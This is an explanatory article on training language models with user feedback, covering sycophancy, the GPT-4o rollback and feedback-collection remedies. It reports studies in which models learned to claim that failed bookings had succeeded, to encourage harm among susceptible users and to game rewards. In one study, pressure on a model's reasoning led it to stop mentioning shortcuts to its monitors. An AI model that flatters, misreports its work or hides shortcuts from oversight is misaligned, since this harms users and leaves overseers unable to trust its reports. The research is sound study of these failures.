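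Developers sometimes catch cheats in simulations, too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes practice tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out part of the deleted code from it. In another, it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct the missing interface. Cursor caught both with AI monitoring tools.

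Live responses are also only part of Composer's training. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Composer 2 practised on a large set of simulated coding sessions. It received extra rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as making a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished. Engineers also watched for new habits and sometimes added rewards to change them, for instance when the model began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments.

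A single reward is less informative on longer tasks, because a session may contain hundreds of tool calls and one bad call hardly affects the final result. Cursor dealt with this in Composer 2.5 by adding a short written hint at the point where the model went wrong, such as a list of the available tools. The hint changes which words the model is likely to write next, and engineers then train the model to give the same probabilities without the hint, for that one message only. But a person or some software first has to identify which message was at fault and what would have been better, and a thumbs down at the end of a session doesn't show either.

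## Which behaviour training on clicks strengthens and which it removes

Companies usually combine several rewards, so a behaviour that users like can spread even when another reward counts against it. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on a company's main reward but 0.5 higher on a reward based on thumbs ratings. If the main reward has a weight of M and the user reward a weight of U, the flattering answer's overall advantage is:

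advantage = 0.5U − 0.2M

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one when U, the weight of the thumbs ratings, is more than 0.4 times M, the weight of the main reward. With M at 0.8 and U at 0.2, the frank answer scores higher by 0.06. If engineers move half of the main reward's weight to a new reward for using recent information, on which the two answers score the same, M falls to 0.4. The flattering answer then scores higher by 0.02, even though U is still 0.2.

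### How a small advantage spreads

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, calculate how such an advantage changes a model. They study a common form of training that raises the reward while penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training rescales the probability of each answer:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

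Here β is the strength of the training, and ∝ means "in proportion to". If every flattering answer has the same advantage over every frank one, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(β × advantage). A model that flatters users in 10% of its answers starts with odds of 1 to 9. Its share of flattering answers rises to 45% if β × advantage is 2, and falls to 1.5% if it is −2. The same procedure can therefore spread a behaviour or nearly remove it, and a tiny advantage is enough if the training is strong.

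In this ideal case, training can only rescale what the model already does. If the model never flatters anyone, there is nothing to multiply.

The average score can also be misleading, because strong training favours the few answers with the highest scores. Suppose all frank answers score 0, while 95% of flattering answers score −0.5 and the other 5% score 3. Flattery scores lower on average, and weak training (β = 0.2) makes it slightly rarer. But at β = 1 it becomes more common, because the few high-scoring flattering answers outweigh the rest. An engineer who tested the reward in a short, weak training run could conclude that it discouraged flattery, then find that the full run increased it.

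Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When they used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several answers, picking from more answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

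Reward models of this kind usually learn from annotators who compare answers to someone else's question. Shapira and colleagues suspect that ratings from the people who asked the questions would favour agreement more strongly, because those people are more likely to share the mistake in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but if they're right, it would affect thumbs ratings, nearly all of which come from the person who asked.

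### Behaviour that no reward asks for

A behaviour can also spread because it tends to occur in the same answers as something else that earns a reward. The farewells in Meta's system are one example. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation from evolutionary biology describes this process:

change in a trait = covariance between the trait and how much training boosts each answer

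A trait becomes more common if it tends to appear in the answers that training makes more likely, whether or not the trait caused their high reward. Soubki and colleagues compare this to a Soviet experiment in which researchers bred foxes only for tameness, but the foxes also developed floppy ears and spotted coats.

Researchers tested the equation on a very small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt mentioned an answer that another person had suggested, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. They trained separate models with suggestions that were right between 10% and 90% of the time, then tested them all with wrong suggestions.

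Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. Models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions, weren't influenced by suggestions at the end of training. Following a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so a model that struggles with arithmetic gains from agreeing. A stronger model would gain less, because it could work out the answer itself.

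The experiment used no user ratings, and its reward was not faulty. The result suggests that a company can't prevent sycophancy just by removing flattery from the qualities it rewards. If agreeable answers also tend to be the clear, polite ones that users give a thumbs up, training on those ratings may make the model agree with users more.

The equation explains a change between two versions of a model after it has happened, but it can't forecast the rest of training. Researchers are still developing ways to trace such changes to their causes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

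Studies also disagree about how much sycophancy comes from post-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to a common measure, how often a model changes its answer after a user states an opinion. A model may change its answer because the opinion had a strong effect or because it only weakly favoured its original answer. Across 13 model versions from before and after post-training, how strongly the model favoured its original answer varied far more than the effect of the opinion.

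### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case from a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI checked the update in several ways before the launch.

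| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B tests with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers said the model felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' doubts and rolled out the new version on 24 and 25 April 2025. It later wrote that this version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when one user mockingly asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

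By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests could not have been an independent check on the new reward, because they also counted thumbs ratings. If training had raised the predicted number of thumbs up by making the model flatter people, the ratings in the tests would have shown the flattery as an improvement. The tests also included side-by-side choices and patterns of use, but these can favour a flattering model too, because they also depend on what users like.

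### How much of it the thumbs explain

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The company adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI has no evidence that it does so in general.

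Neither of OpenAI's accounts compares the update with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs reward. The thumbs reward is therefore a suspected contributor, and nobody outside the company can tell how much it contributed. This is hard to judge from the outcome alone because a flattering answer can win when the user reward goes up, the main reward goes down, or both, as the invented example at the start of this section shows.

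Hill and Valentino-DeVries, drawing on the newspaper's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report a more definite conclusion. OpenAI teams examined what went into the update and found that they had given too much weight to the chats users liked.

According to the investigation, OpenAI tested several candidates for the launch. Four employees said users preferred the answers of one candidate, called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate people and keep them talking. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy, but according to OpenAI, its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result.

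The restored version, called GG, dated from March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain the March version's sycophancy. But OpenAI described thumbs ratings in its first account as a regular part of how it teaches its models, so earlier versions may have learned from them in another way.

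User feedback also helped expose the fault. OpenAI's most vocal users complained about the flattery right away, and the company monitored user feedback, among other things, that weekend. These users objected in their own words to a pattern they had noticed, whereas a thumbs rating applies to only one answer.

OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests look good. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. It called the signal "often useful", since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong.

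Long-term satisfaction is hard to measure, and whether people return to a product is a poor substitute for it. HH did well on how often users came back daily. OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

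### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when user feedback is the only reward. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training, in four settings.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
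| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking | No mention of a failed booking | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A choice that felt good in the short term | To leave out the risks and encourage the choice |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

Language models played the users and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the model on them with KTO, and repeated the process with new conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, though the original model had shown almost none outside the advice setting. Similar training also made Google's Gemma 2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters.

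In one booking conversation, the user wants three tickets to *Hamilton*. The assistant asks for the date and theatre, then sends a request to the booking system, which returns an error. The user can't see the request or the error. The user tends to give a low rating if the assistant reports the problem, but is pleased if it says the tickets are booked.

The model learned to avoid the low rating for reporting an error. It would claim success, raise doubts about the plan (for example, by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather), or keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

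### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with two kinds of user. Susceptible users, whose profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, rated harmful encouragement highly. The others, whose profiles suggested independence, preferred sound advice.

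Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour almost only with them. It could do this without profiles that labelled anyone as gullible, because it could use other differences between susceptible users and the rest.

This kind of harm is hard to see in averages. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied with a model, and a new version raises satisfaction among the susceptible 2% to 100% by encouraging their worst impulses. Overall satisfaction rises to 80.4%, so an A/B test would slightly favour the new version. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

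Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same on them as the original model. The tests contained none of the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

This kind of targeting is easier with user feedback than with paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what works on annotators in general. But a user's messages and saved memories reveal a lot about the person who will press the button.

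### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. One was to mix examples from existing safety datasets into each round of training. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. But the model scored better on standard safety tests, so a company relying on them might have thought the remedy had worked.

The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

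In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter detected false confirmations more easily than discouraging questions. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed.

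The researchers also let one trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost never led it to avoid giving harmful advice, and usually justified the advice as good for the user. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so this doesn't prove that the model intended to manipulate anyone. But someone who checked the reasoning for openly bad motives would have found few.

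### How far the simulations apply to real users

No real person took part, which is an obvious objection. The researchers decided what ratings susceptible users would give harmful answers, and the booking system failed every time. They acknowledge that harmful choices reliably lead to good experiences in the advice setting, which is unrealistic.

The training also differed from that of most products. User feedback was the only reward, whereas Meta gave its heart reward much less weight than helpfulness. Every simulated answer received a score, but real users rate few answers. If users rated 0.6% of messages, as Google's programmers did, and 2% of users were susceptible, susceptible users would provide only about 120 ratings per million messages. Other users' ratings and noise might obscure the effect of these ratings, although a large product handles enough messages to collect many of them.

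Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. Their argument requires only that a small minority of users reward harmful answers, which is plausible given that Claude users have approved of conversations that could distort their beliefs. They also cite a study from the same period in which models trained on human judgements learned to mislead real evaluators about factual questions and code.

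An experiment on the public would raise ethical problems because it would involve training a chatbot on vulnerable people's reactions to see whether it began to harm them. The simulations are good evidence that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they can't show how common it is in products.

### Removing a failure or hiding its sign

The booking model received fewer complaints without making any more bookings. It removed the error message but didn't fix the failure behind it. Complaints fall both when failures become rarer and when users notice fewer of them, so a drop in complaints doesn't show whether the failures were fixed.

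In a hypothetical example, an assistant fails 1,000 times, and users notice half of the failures and complain about 2% of the ones they notice, so the company gets ten complaints. Complaints would drop to five if training halved the number of failures, but they would also drop to five if training left all 1,000 failures in place and made them half as noticeable.

Which behaviour training strengthens depends partly on what the model can do. The simulated assistant couldn't repair the booking system, so honesty always led to a poor rating and concealment was the only way to please the user. If the system had worked on a second attempt, training might have taught the model to try again. Cursor's model also avoided bad scores by issuing broken commands, which the company had excluded from the training data.

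Google found a similar effect in training without user feedback. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, not used for any product, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run concerned reward hacking, such as taking a shortcut to pass a test without solving the task. The figures come from a passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

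| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

From the reasoning alone, the model would have appeared to be taking far fewer shortcuts. If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how many it took, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run in which the training no longer evaluated the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports the explanation that pressure on the reasoning had made the model stop mentioning them.

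A direct penalty for sycophancy could have the same weakness. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model endorses a user's false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but it requires software that can reliably detect agreement. Agreement may be implicit, as when an answer mentions only the facts that support the user's view. They warn that training could exploit the detector's mistakes.

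### Failures that user feedback can reduce

Training on clicks works best against failures that are common, easy to see and widely disliked, provided the model can already do better. Needless refusals meet these conditions. If a hypothetical model refuses 30% of harmless requests, and refusals have a disadvantage of 2 after multiplying by β, Shapira and colleagues' formula predicts that training would cut the refusal rate to about 5%.

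Training on hearts had a much smaller effect at Meta. Unnecessary refusals fell by about one percentage point at the lower heart weight and hardly at all at the higher one. Safety violations rose in both cases, so part of the drop in refusals may have come from the model becoming more willing to answer any request, including those it should have refused.

Users' reports of false answers helped OpenAI train GPT-4 to make up fewer facts. These users had identified a specific fault, and engineers could check whether they were right. However, the method could address only errors that somebody had noticed.

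Users also easily spot "laziness", where a model leaves part of a task undone. A programmer who asks for a complete function and gets one with the comment "add the rest here" knows at once that something is missing. ChatGPT's complaint menu once had an option for laziness, which would have helped OpenAI find examples. But even with a fault this obvious, a change that seems to fix it may not.

| What the user complains about | A real improvement | A change that could also stop the complaint |
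|---|---|---|
| A needless refusal | Answering harmless requests | Answering dangerous requests as well |
| Unfinished code | Writing the missing part | Writing code that looks complete but does nothing |
| A factual error | Correcting the fact | Stating the error more confidently |
| Gushing praise | Giving an honest assessment | Endorsing the same bad idea in a calmer tone |

The false remedies work only until users notice them. Code that does nothing will probably fail the first time someone runs it, and the programmer can then complain again. But if the model calmly endorses a bad business plan, the user may not object until the money is gone.

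Sycophancy can decline when the reward favours correcting the user. On most of Shapira and colleagues' prompts, choosing the highest-scoring answer made models less likely to accept a user's mistake. Public complaints also led to the withdrawal of the HH version within days, because its praise was so excessive that people mocked it. Its replacement was less extreme, and hundreds of millions of people went back to using it, even though Altman considered it too flattering as well.

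## Ways to collect feedback that miss less

A company can learn about failures less obvious than the HH version's flattery by changing whom it asks, when it asks, what it asks, or what it does with the answers. These changes help, respectively, with noticing the fault, clicking the button, expressing what went wrong, and converting the complaint into a reward.

### Asking a random sample of users

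With thumbs buttons, users decide when to give an opinion. If a company instead picks sessions at random and asks users about them, unhappy users are no more likely than happy ones to be asked.

Anthropic lets developers set the probability that Claude Code's session survey appears, or turn it off. Pressing "Dismiss" also counts as a response, so Anthropic can presumably tell how many people saw the survey and declined to answer. The survey is on by default even for customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, where error reports and the /feedback command are off. It therefore reaches people who seldom send Anthropic anything else, though developers who turn it off may differ from those who don't.

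Random selection can't make people answer. If a share r of the people asked respond, and a share s of those are satisfied, the satisfaction of everyone asked must lie between two limits:

lowest possible satisfaction = r × s

highest possible satisfaction = r × s + (1 − r)

Suppose 90% of respondents are satisfied. If 80% of the people asked respond, true satisfaction among everyone asked is between 72% and 92%. If only 30% respond, it could be anywhere from 27% to 97%. The extremes are unlikely, but the company can't rule them out from the answers alone. Nonresponse also limits propensity weighting, because the company knows how likely it was to ask each user but not how likely each user was to answer.

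A company could get more feedback by giving people something in return. OpenAI said in April 2025 that users would be able to give real-time feedback that changes their own conversations. That is a better reason to click than the chance of improving a later model, but it would also bring in more personal preferences, such as a request for vegan recipes, that shouldn't change the model for everyone.

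In *Introducing*, Benenson (2026) complains that when Claude Code seems to get worse, he can't tell whether the model or his own code is to blame. Anthropic's survey data might settle this, but users never see the totals. Benenson built an independent survey tool, Code Canary, to collect such ratings. Its users choose whether to take part, so its ratings are also subject to the selection effect.

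The same is true of the opt-in "alpha" tests that OpenAI planned after the GPT-4o update, which would let people comment on a model before its launch. Volunteers may write more useful comments than randomly chosen users, but their comments can't show how common a problem is. Anthropic's business customers can also run surveys. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* explains that administrators choose who sees the questions, so the answers will skew positive if an administrator surveys only the most enthusiastic team.

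Even a well-run random survey is a poor way to find rare failures. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about one in 1,300 Claude conversations. If a company surveyed users about 10,000 random conversations and 30% answered, it would get responses for roughly two or three such conversations, probably from users who were pleased with them. Random surveys are better at detecting a sudden drop in quality that affects many people, because the company asks at the same rate before and after the drop.

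### Asking when the user seems unhappy

Most people surveyed at random have nothing to report. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, tried asking only when a user seemed dissatisfied. Their "self-feeding chatbot" made small talk and estimated from each message whether the user was happy with its last reply. If the estimate fell below 0.5, it apologised and asked, "What should I have said instead?" The researchers then trained the chatbot to predict users' answers.

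They compared several ways of deciding when to ask:

| How the chatbot decided to ask | Requests that followed a bad reply | Bad replies that led to a request |
|---|---|---|
| It was unsure what to say, with the limit set to catch most bad replies | 39% | 99% |
| It was unsure what to say, with the limit set so that half the requests were right | 50% | 4% |
| The user wrote a phrase that often shows annoyance | 91% | 27% |
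| A classifier trained on 1,000 rated replies predicted dissatisfaction | 84% | 84% |

The chatbot's own uncertainty was almost useless for recognising its mistakes, partly because many different replies can be fine in small talk. A classifier that used the user's reaction worked much better. However, the researchers had left out replies that people rated 2 out of 5, which probably made the classifier's task easier than it would be in a product.

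Asking users improved the chatbot's ability to pick the correct reply out of 20 options. Trained on 20,000 examples of human conversation, it was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 answers that users gave to its question raised this to 37.8%, and also adding 60,000 messages from satisfied users raised it to 39.7%. With 131,000 human examples, the two additions together raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%. On average, 20,000 requested answers improved accuracy about as much as 60,000 ordinary messages, perhaps because each answer addressed a mistake the chatbot had made.

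This experiment used crowdworkers, who had more reason to answer than someone busy with a spreadsheet. The chatbot also asked for a new topic after each correction, which would frustrate someone in the middle of a task.

Real users also make their dissatisfaction less clear. Shi, Dinan and colleagues at Meta built a similar classifier in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022). When people had explained what was wrong after every bad reply, reading the next message raised the classifier's accuracy from about 75% to 95%. With the public version of BlenderBot 3, where people could say nothing or change the subject, reading that message raised a combined score for precision and completeness only from 65 to 71 out of 100.

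Politeness can also make a failure look like a success. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained a very small model to shop in a simulated online store. Each night, the model learned from the attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. After the model failed to buy anything for one user, the user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the software that scored users' reactions gave this one the top score. In three of five test runs, the model learned from such failures on the first night and almost completely stopped buying things.

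A later version of the software first checked whether the user had judged the result at all. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%, but it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Kongsilp had added warm thanks for failed attempts to its training after seeing the collapse, so it may do less well with kinds of politeness missing from that training.

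Asking users what went wrong when they seem displeased can bring in complaints from people who would never look for a button, and it lets them explain the problem in their own words. But someone who believes a false answer shows no displeasure, so they are never asked.

### Asking again after the outcome

A later rating can catch some faults that users couldn't see at first. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *RLHS* that someone who rates advice immediately is partly rating the outcome they expect. An assistant can therefore raise its rating by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic. If the user rates the advice after seeing the outcome, false optimism no longer raises the rating.

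Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and might expose people to harm, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A language model played a customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, who asked a chatbot about three products and decided whether to buy one. The model also chose the better of two conversations. For one chatbot, it judged straight after the conversation, while for the other it first learned whether the purchase met the requirement. The simulated outcome didn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot couldn't improve it by lying.

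The researchers then tested the two chatbots with 200 people, who shopped in the same way and rated the service before and after learning the outcome.

| Result with real participants | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
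| Regret rate (buyers returning the item) | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that used the first rating would have found almost no difference between these chatbots, but the second rating showed a large one. In one simplified example from the simulations, the chatbot trained on immediate judgements claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

This was an unusually easy case for a later rating because the purchase had one clear requirement, the outcome arrived within minutes, and only one conversation could have influenced it. The judgements used in training also didn't come from real users. The method had only a small effect on a separate test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate judgements 0.700, and the one trained on later judgements 0.667.

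A later rating doesn't help if the user still can't see the outcome. Kongsilp also tested the small model as a customer service agent, with simulated customers who couldn't see whether it had changed their booking or order. The software classified their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted for training were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for.

### Linking a later outcome to one answer

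Advice about someone's life is harder to judge than advice about a television. Suppose a user asks an assistant 40 questions about their job, and one answer persuades them to resign. Three months later they regret it and give the assistant a low rating. If the company applies that rating to all 40 answers, it wrongly penalizes 39 of them. It could ask the user which answer was responsible, but in Wu's experiment people readily gave reasons for choices they hadn't made, so the user's memory may be unreliable. If the user has stopped using the product, the company may be unable to ask. The user might also have resigned without the advice.

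With a long A/B test, a company doesn't have to work out which answer caused a later effect, because it can survey both groups after a few months. Ibrahim and colleagues found that satisfaction with real-life social interactions differed by 0.19 points between people who had used a sycophantic AI and people who had used a neutral one. If individual scores have a standard deviation of one point, a company would need about 430 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. With a 5% response rate, it would have to ask around 8,700 people in each group, which is easy for a company with many users.

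The result would show which version to keep, but not which answers to reward, so it would be more useful for blocking a launch than for training. It would also arrive late, because Cursor can update Composer every five hours and could release hundreds of newer versions during a three-month test.

OpenAI has published little about how it handles these problems, despite its promise to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reports that OpenAI has changed how it uses feedback and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but gives no method or results. OpenAI does look at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but the student who has an assistant do every maths exercise would also return daily.

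OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The example it published has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither lets the user say that the conversation was a waste of time. "This" could also refer to either the conversation or the reminder. OpenAI doesn't say whether it counts these clicks as feedback, but they would be hard to interpret if it does.

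### Asking about particular errors

A company can also ask more specific questions. Ten yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error have 1,024 possible sets of answers, while a thumbs rating has two. Detailed complaints are also easier to turn into useful rewards. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Zeqiu Wu and colleagues had annotators mark the parts of an answer that were irrelevant or false, and note missing information. They trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault, so training could penalise a false sentence without penalising the correct ones around it. On questions that needed long answers, this worked better than training on people's overall preferences. The 2026 experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues also support asking for detail, although they concern fixing single answers rather than training.

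Those annotators were working through a form, but few ChatGPT users would answer ten questions about a recipe. A company could instead ask each user one of the ten at random. If 10,000 people answered, it would have about 1,000 answers on each kind of error, but it would know less about which errors occur together.

Specific questions can also prompt people to check something they would have overlooked. If an assistant asked, "Does this summary include the notice period?", the tenant with the incomplete lease summary might go back and look. But the company would have to know which clause matters, and the tenant would have to be willing to read the lease. The crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues had a list of errors to check, and confident wording still misled them. Detailed labels can therefore help users describe the faults they notice without doing much to reveal hidden ones.

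### Training on what people wrote

When engineers turn a written comment into a number, they lose most of its meaning. "Redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" might both become 0.8. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, avoid this by making the comment part of the training text. Their method has five steps:

1. A model writes eight answers to each question. The researchers drop questions that it always gets right or always gets wrong, and keep one right and one wrong answer to each of the others.
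2. Another model, GPT-5-nano, writes a comment on each answer.
3. The researchers put the comment before the question and train the first model to write the answer that received it. It learns from bad answers as well as good ones, because the comment shows which is which.
4. They then put a favourable comment before a new question, and the model writes the kind of answer that would earn it.
5. GPT-5-nano comments on these new answers, and the researchers train the model again with the new comments.

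In the ideal case, the trained model follows this rule:

probability of an answer, given a comment ∝ original probability of the answer × probability that it would receive the comment

Suppose a model gives a clear answer 20% of the time and a muddled one 80% of the time. Clear answers receive the comment "Correct and clear" 60% of the time, and muddled ones 5% of the time. Then 12% of all answers are clear and receive the comment, and 4% are muddled and receive it. When the engineers put "Correct and clear" before the question, the model should therefore give a clear answer 12/16, or 75%, of the time.

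Luo and colleagues tested this on five sets of maths problems.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Comments on the original model's answers | 28.8% |
| Correct answers only | 30.4% |
| Numerical scores from GPT-5-nano, with reinforcement learning | 38.4% |
| Comments on the original model's answers, then on new ones | 38.7% |

The full method matched training on numerical scores but didn't clearly beat it. But the model had learned what the comments meant. On one set of problems, it got 68.5% right after a favourable comment and 17.1% after a harshly critical one.

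GPT-5-nano, not real users, wrote these comments, imitating both casual users and professional reviewers. In a smaller test, training on the casual comments gave 32.8% accuracy, compared with 35.3% for the professional ones. Maths problems also have checkable answers, unlike most advice. Comments can mislead a model much as numbers do. When the favourable comments included praise for being concise, the model's answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable. Luo and colleagues think concise answers earned more praise for concision, which made the next ones even shorter.

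The method would also preserve users' blind spots. Suppose a model flatters people in 10% of its answers. Half of those answers get the comment "Great advice", but only 20% of the frank answers do. If engineers ask for answers that would earn "Great advice", the formula predicts that 22% of them will be flattering.

Shi and colleagues used comments from crowdworkers rather than members of the public. They trained one model to read a bad reply and the comment on it, then write a better reply. The model wrote 60 candidates for each case, and the satisfaction classifier picked the one most likely to please. Training the chatbot on these corrected replies worked better than using only the corrections people had written. The researchers tried to leave out comments such as "You are talking nonsense!", which show that a reply is bad but not how to fix it.

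The written hints for Composer 2.5 also describe what the model should have done, but Cursor describes writing them itself and doesn't mention using programmers' comments. There is still little evidence on how well these methods would work with comments from ordinary users, and the dispute over feedback in conversations suggests that unfiltered complaints could do some harm.

### Keeping ratings out of the reward

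A company could also read the feedback users send without training on it. If a thumbs down leads an engineer to a conversation with a serious fault, the engineer can look for similar cases, write a test for the fault and train the model on examples that experts have checked. The model then gets no reward for pleasing the person who clicked. Anthropic does part of this with its session survey, which it excludes from training.

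This also keeps the ratings useful as an independent check in A/B tests, which they were not for the GPT-4o update. But clicks would still shape the model if the company always released the candidate with the highest approval share.

To catch failures that users can't report, the company needs separate tests, such as the sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised after that update. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 system card that sycophancy in early A/B tests had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paid users. These tests measured sycophancy itself, so they could detect an improvement even if users didn't like it.

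OpenAI later added tests for emotional reliance, a problem that the people affected may never complain about. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI estimates that the update reduced inadequate responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. Language models graded the answers in its published tests. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the error rates on those tests don't show how often the failures occur in ordinary use.

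Finding out how common a failure is requires examining real conversations, including unrated ones, which reduces users' privacy. Cox (2026) used leaked documents to report in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these chats contained sensitive personal information. Software can do much of the reading, but people still have to check its judgements, and the conversations that reveal manipulation or dependence are likely to be among the most private.

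### The case against leaving users out

Experts and paid raters have their own biases. Liang and colleagues cite research showing that raters make mistakes because they are short of time, information or expertise, and that they disagree with each other. Raters also don't have to use the answers they rate, so they may prefer a thorough answer to a programmer's question when the programmer only needed one line of code. Written rules have a similar weakness, because the people who write them decide what counts as a good answer before they know what users will ask.

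Replacing users with annotators would not remove the bias towards agreement either, since Shapira and colleagues found it in reward models of a kind usually trained on feedback from annotators. Using a model as its own judge can be worse. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, the small model started at about 13 out of 100. When it was trained on attempts it had judged successful, it averaged 55 after one week but only 27 after two. A model trained on the true outcomes reached 62 in the first week and stayed there. Larger models may judge themselves better, but the experiment shows how a judge's mistakes can build up when each night's training depends on the previous night's.

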